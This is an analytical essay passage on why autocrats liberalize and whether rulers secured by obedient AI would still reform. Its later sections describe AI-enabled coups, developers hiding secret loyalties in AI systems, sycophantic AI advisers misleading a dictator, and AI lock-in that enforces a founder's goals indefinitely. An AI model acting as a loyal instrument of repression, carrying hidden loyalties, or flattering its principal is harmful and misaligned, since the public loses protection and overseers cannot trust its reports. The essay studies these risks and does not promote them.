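Calculation may largely determine when a leader begins to liberalize, while conviction may largely determine whether he reverses course once the opening threatens him. Chiang acted as his health failed, and de Klerk acted after events in Eastern Europe had weakened the ANC's allies. Gorbachev turned to contested elections after officials had obstructed his economic reforms. When voters rejected many of those officials in 1989, he let the results stand. Bashar al-Assad, by contrast, soon ended Syria's Damascus Spring.

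The claim about timing is fairly well supported, because historians can compare the dates of pressures with the dates of decisions. Bhutan is the main exception, since no immediate threat explains why its king acted when he did.

The claim that conviction keeps leaders from reversing course is much weaker. It becomes circular if the only evidence of a leader's conviction is that he did not turn back. Gorbachev is the best case because he had ruled out force in Eastern Europe three years before he had to decide whether to use it, but the crackdowns in Baku and Vilnius show that his restraint had limits. De Klerk and Juan Carlos had practical reasons to keep going, and Chiang never had to choose whether to turn back. Openings can also survive without a leader's conviction, as in Chile, where Pinochet tried to overturn his 1988 defeat and the other commanders stopped him.

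## Would rulers secured by AI still have reasons to reform?

Pinochet could not overturn his defeat in 1988 because he needed other commanders to send their men into the streets. An AI-secured ruler is a hypothetical ruler who would not need such cooperation, because AI systems that obey him could find his opponents, arrest or kill them, and run the country without human officers or officials who might refuse. No government met this demanding definition in 2026, but imagining such a ruler helps to separate the causes of reform that came from a ruler's need for other people from those that did not.

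### What AI does for autocrats now

Many governments are buying AI to watch their citizens. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites a March 2026 study that found 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on such systems, including over $470 million by Nigeria. This spending reflects what governments hope the systems will do and doesn't establish that they work.

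The best evidence that AI surveillance tools work comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined 9,267 reports of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of police purchases of facial recognition, drawn from a database of about three million government contracts. Simply comparing places with more and less facial recognition would have been misleading, because police bought more of it after unrest. The researchers instead used weather, which can make protest more likely but which police can't control. They used a statistical procedure to select the combinations of thunder, rain, visibility and other conditions that best predicted unrest, then checked whether the same weather led to less unrest where police already had more AI.

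An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much places typically differ) in police AI cut the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter. The effect fell by at least half where police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside public security made no difference either, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run local governments. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

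Unlike the weather, the purchases were not random, so places with more police AI may also have repressed people more effectively in other ways. The estimate of a quarter is also imprecise. It narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance in the simplest version of the test, but meets it once the researchers control for income, population and government revenue. Beraja and colleagues do not believe that China owes its stability mainly to AI. Their contract data end in 2019, and AI has become far more capable since.

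Newer research shows how much China still relies on people. Its cities employ grid workers, who monitor households and settle disputes in their neighbourhoods. A team of researchers collected 51,611 contracts and found that cities now watch these workers too, with GPS tracking and body cameras (described by the Population Studies and Training Center, Brown University, 2026). Watching either citizens or grid workers can reduce protest. Research published by the Social Science Research Council found that having more human agents made complaints less likely to grow into unrest, but having more cameras did not. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that earlier studies disagree because they lump cameras, which people notice and avoid, together with software that identifies individuals so that officials can intervene.

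Surveillance may also become less effective. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that people obey less as they get used to being watched and reconsider the risks. Using a theoretical model, Nandong finds in *State surveillance and collective dissent* that surveillance can frighten citizens but also give them an opportunity to coordinate. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* also rejects the view that AI simply benefits autocracies.

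In all of this research, AI helps the government find people, but human police still have to arrest them. A ruler secured by AI would differ from Xi Jinping mainly in not needing human police to make the arrests.

### Fear of revolt

AI would weaken the threat of revolution more than almost any other cause of reform. In the example of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the elite had to offer democracy because a revolution was worth 150 to the citizens and the elite's best promise was worth only 125. If AI-run forces cut the chance of a successful revolution to one in five, attempting one would be worth 0.2 × 150 = 30, even before subtracting the punishment for failure. The elite could then prevent an attempt with a single payment of 30.

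AI might also make the elite's promises more believable. If the elite could bind an AI system to pay citizens 100 in each of the two periods, and nobody could later change its instructions, the promise would be worth 200, and citizens would do better to accept it than to revolt, even though they would still have no vote.

The hypothetical assumes that the ruler has much better AI than his opponents. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) also considers the opposite danger, that powerful AI spreads to private groups and governments lose their authority. A ruler in that position would have new enemies to fear, but a company with its own AI forces would have little reason to demand votes for everyone.

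### Workers, taxpayers and soldiers

South Africa's unions could put pressure on the government because industry needed African workers. If machines had run the mines, strikes would have cost mine owners little. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how AI and humanoid robots could end the mutual dependence between capital owners and workers. Military power would no longer depend on population size. Elites would then have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, and none to support a basic income for people who had lost their jobs. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic.

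There may be early evidence from China that surveillance weakens rulers' reasons to make concessions. Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, found that digital surveillance in Chinese counties led to more targeted arrests and fewer public goods. A government that can identify its most determined opponents has less need to win everyone else's goodwill with public goods.

Rulers also need officials to carry out their orders. If AI systems had done this for Gorbachev, he could have pursued his economic reforms without asking voters to discipline the officials who obstructed them. He might then have had more success with those reforms and never democratized.

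### Divided elites

Geddes thought officers gave up power because they feared a split army and could return to careers in the barracks. Neither motive would apply to machines, so an exit from power like Brazil's would become very unlikely.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made a related argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power by force has so far needed help from many people, some of whom may refuse. AI that can replace soldiers and officials removes the need for their cooperation. They worry most about AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, secret loyalties that developers hide in systems that seem to serve the state, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

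Secret loyalties threaten the ruler as well. He would depend on whoever built and maintained his AI systems, and he might be unable to tell whether the systems really obeyed him. A handful of engineers could replace him in a coup without liberalizing the regime.

If a ruling group shared control of the systems, the divisions that O'Donnell and Schmitter thought essential could survive, though only among a very small number of people. Suppose a party's leaders agreed that the AI forces could act only with the approval of five of the seven people at the top. That would protect all seven from the public, but they could still quarrel, and three who disagreed could block a crackdown. Chile's junta had a similar rule that required its decisions to be unanimous.

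### Foreign dependence

Countries with AI would still need trade, credit and allies, which mattered in Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, and AI could increase that need. The African systems are often bought on credit, and a government that runs its police on imported technology gives its supplier some of the influence that Reagan had over Chun in 1987. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese firms were about three times as likely to start exporting after they won police contracts in places with recent unrest. But an autocracy that supplies the technology is unlikely to use its influence to demand free elections.

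The country with the best AI would be much harder for other countries to influence. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* suggests that AI-powered armies, or the threat of them, could make that country stronger than the rest of the world combined. In that case, only the rulers of weaker countries would still face foreign pressure to reform.

### Confidence of winning

A popular ruling party could still expect to win free elections, and AI would make it easier for the party to check whether it was popular enough. AI that monitored people's private messages and behavior might give China's leaders the estimate of their support that they now lack. But ruling parties reform partly because they see a warning that their power has peaked. If AI kept a party safe after it lost its popularity, that warning would not matter much. The party could put off reform, as Singapore's PAP has, without running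 the risk that UMNO took by waiting.

An accurate estimate would probably be harder to get than this implies. People who know the government reads their messages change what they write. Predicting who will cause trouble is also difficult. Anastasopoulos and Lian, in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point out that a government must choose between missing real challengers and accusing innocent people.

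Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 10 million will organize protests, and a system identifies 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 950 organizers and almost 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged are organizers. A stricter threshold would clear most of the innocent people but miss more of the organizers. This trade-off is a serious problem for a government that has to send police officers to 100,000 homes and worry about making enemies there. A ruler secured by AI could easily investigate everyone on the list and would have less to fear from their anger.

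AI advisers might also mislead him. Developers train chatbots partly on what users approve of, which can teach them to agree with the user. Dictators are especially dangerous to contradict. A model trained on censored text would also contain little information about the grievances that censors had removed. So a ruler might hear from his AI what Traoré wanted to hear from his ministers in Mali. A ruler who wanted bad news could avoid some of this by using a foreign model or keeping an uncensored one for himself.

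### Mistakes that no longer matter

The most common mistakes in Treisman's count, such as alienating the army, would do little harm to a ruler with an obedient AI army. Better forecasts would prevent some mistakes, but the ruler's ability to recover from them would probably matter more.

The softliner from the earlier example valued a limited opening that society accepted at 10, the status quo at 8, a full transition to democracy at 5 and a crackdown at 3, so opening made sense only if the chance of acceptance was above 60 per cent.

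Now suppose AI makes a crackdown certain to work, with little bloodshed and no risk of mutiny, so that he values it at 7. If society refuses to stop, he will crack down, because 7 is better than 5. If society accepts the limits with probability *p*, opening is worth 10*p* + 7(1 − *p*), which is more than 8 when *p* is above one-third.

This softliner would therefore open his regime more often than before. With an even chance that people accept his limits, opening is worth 8.5 to him. Under the old values it was worth 7.5, and he would have stayed closed. People who knew that he could and would crack down might also be more willing to accept his limits. But none of his openings would lead to democracy, because each would end in either controlled liberalization or repression.

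Flattering advisers would matter less for the same reason. A ruler who wrongly believed he was popular might call an election, as Pinochet did, but he could ignore the result. He would lose power by mistake only if he handed over control of the AI systems before he knew the result.

### Safety after leaving office

Many rulers hold on to power because they fear ending up in prison, as Roh and Chun did. If AI could protect a former ruler for the rest of his life, he would risk less by giving up power.

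Suppose the softliner dislikes a transition mostly because he fears prison, and reliable protection raises the value of a transition to him from 5 to 7.5. He now prefers it to a crackdown, which is worth 7, so if society refuses to stop at a limited opening, he lets the regime become a democracy. He would also open the regime whenever the chance that society would accept a limited opening was above 20 per cent. In this version AI makes democracy more likely, which is the best argument that security could encourage reform.

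However, it is hard to see how he could keep that protection. He is safe while he rules because he controls the AI forces, and democratizing means giving them up. If he kept a private force strong enough to defeat the state's, he could retake power whenever he liked, and the new government would know it. If his force were weaker, the state could arrest him anyway. An AI guard that could defend him but not attack could solve this, but both sides would have to trust that nobody had hidden other instructions in it. Pinochet used a cruder solution. He stayed on as army commander for eight more years and used the position to put troops on alert.

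### Conviction

A ruler who wants democracy for its own sake does not need to be threatened into reform. The leader in the earlier example who valued a full transition at 9 would still choose it over a crackdown worth 7. Bhutan's king gave up power when he could have kept it by doing nothing, and AI would not have changed that.

AI would also strengthen such a ruler against opponents of reform. Suárez had to win over Franco's deputies and reassure the generals, and Gorbachev's own ministers detained him at his holiday house. An AI-secured ruler could free every prisoner and schedule elections in a day, and no hardliner could stop him. But he could reverse those decisions just as easily, so voters would depend on his good will until someone else controlled the AI systems.

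It is less clear that such rulers would form these convictions. Some of the people around de Klerk and Gorbachev changed their views through contact with opponents, foreigners or inconvenient facts, and they often had that contact because the regime needed something. Afrikaner leaders talked to the ANC because they could not govern black South Africans without some agreement. A ruler who needed nothing from his opponents would have little practical reason to meet them. He could still reform out of conviction, but fewer experiences would push him towards that conviction.

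### Succession

The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession the main weakness of totalitarian regimes. In his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", excerpted in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, he points out that the Soviet Union became less murderous after Stalin died and that China relaxed after Mao. He adds that a regime with freer rivals will fall behind unless it lets future leaders learn about the outside world. What they learn may demoralize them. The Soviet research institutes, which sheltered many of the reformers, fit this pattern well. AI systems could study foreign countries instead, so future leaders would not have to.

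Even if each new ruler is unlikely to be a reformer, at least one reformer becomes likely over enough successions. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each new ruler has an 8 per cent chance of being a reformer, regardless of who came before. The chance that none of ten successive new rulers is a reformer is then 0.92 to the tenth power, or about 43 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 57 per cent. If rulers last 15 years on average, ten successions take 150 years.

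| Over 150 years | Handovers | Chance of a reformer each time | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers last 15 years | 10 | 8% | 57% |
| Longer lives: rulers last 50 years | 3 | 8% | 22% |
| Better screening | 10 | 2% | 18% |
| Longer lives and better screening | 3 | 2% | 6% |
| AI keeps enforcing the founder's wishes | 0 | – | 0% |

The first figure depends on each handover being independent, so it is too high if some regimes are better than others at choosing heirs. Suppose half of all regimes never pick a reformer and the other half pick one in 16 per cent of handovers. The average is still 8 per cent, but the chance that a randomly chosen regime gets at least one reformer in ten handovers falls to 41 per cent.

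A reformer who inherited an AI-secured state would be more likely to succeed than Gorbachev or de Klerk, because no army or party could resist him. Succession might then become the most important remaining route to democracy, which would give the sitting ruler a strong reason to keep reformers from inheriting power.

If rulers lived longer, power would change hands less often. In September 2025 a microphone picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping discussing organ transplants and living to 150, as the Center for Genetics and Society's *To them, ageing is a technical problem* recounts. No treatment can extend life that far yet, and a ruler who lived that long could still change his mind or lose his mental faculties.

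Better screening would make a reformer less likely to take power at each handover. AI could go through everything a candidate had written or said in private since childhood. In another passage from his chapter, quoted on Econlib, Caplan suggests that a regime might use genetic tests to exclude people whose temperament made them likely to be sceptics. An AI-secured ruler could also safely name a capable heir, because the heir could not take over early without access to the AI forces. But even AI could not detect opinions that a candidate had not yet formed, as Gorbachev's case suggests.

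The scenario in the last row of the table requires the most capable technology. 80,000 Hours describes a dictator who gives an AI system full control of the army and surveillance, with orders to keep pursuing his goals after he dies. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the fullest study of whether this could work. It argues that advanced AI could preserve a detailed set of goals for an extremely long time. The AI could store many copies of the goals and compare them to correct errors, much as computers already protect ordinary data. Human institutions drift as people with new opinions join them, which wouldn't happen in an institution run by copies of one unchanging system. The institution would also have to be strong enough that no outside power could destroy it. The argument applies to any goals, so a founder could use the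 same method to preserve a democratic constitution.

The zero in the table is correct only if the system never fails. With even a 0.1 per cent chance of failure each year, the chance of at least one failure would be 14 per cent over 150 years and 63 per cent over 1,000. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that backups can make the yearly risk far smaller. The AI would also have to apply the founder's instructions to situations he never imagined, and it might reach conclusions he would have hated. Fernández-Miranda found a lawful way around Franco's safeguards, but this would be harder with a system built to follow what the founder would have wanted instead of what his words allowed.

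Estimates of how likely this is are little more than guesses. According to 80,000 Hours, Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. The organisation itself roughly calculates that the risk of a permanent totalitarian regime arising in about the next century is below 1 per cent, partly because it expects other countries to resist. Both figures concern regimes that last for millennia, so neither covers an AI-secured ruler who controls one country for 60 years and leaves it to a like-minded heir.
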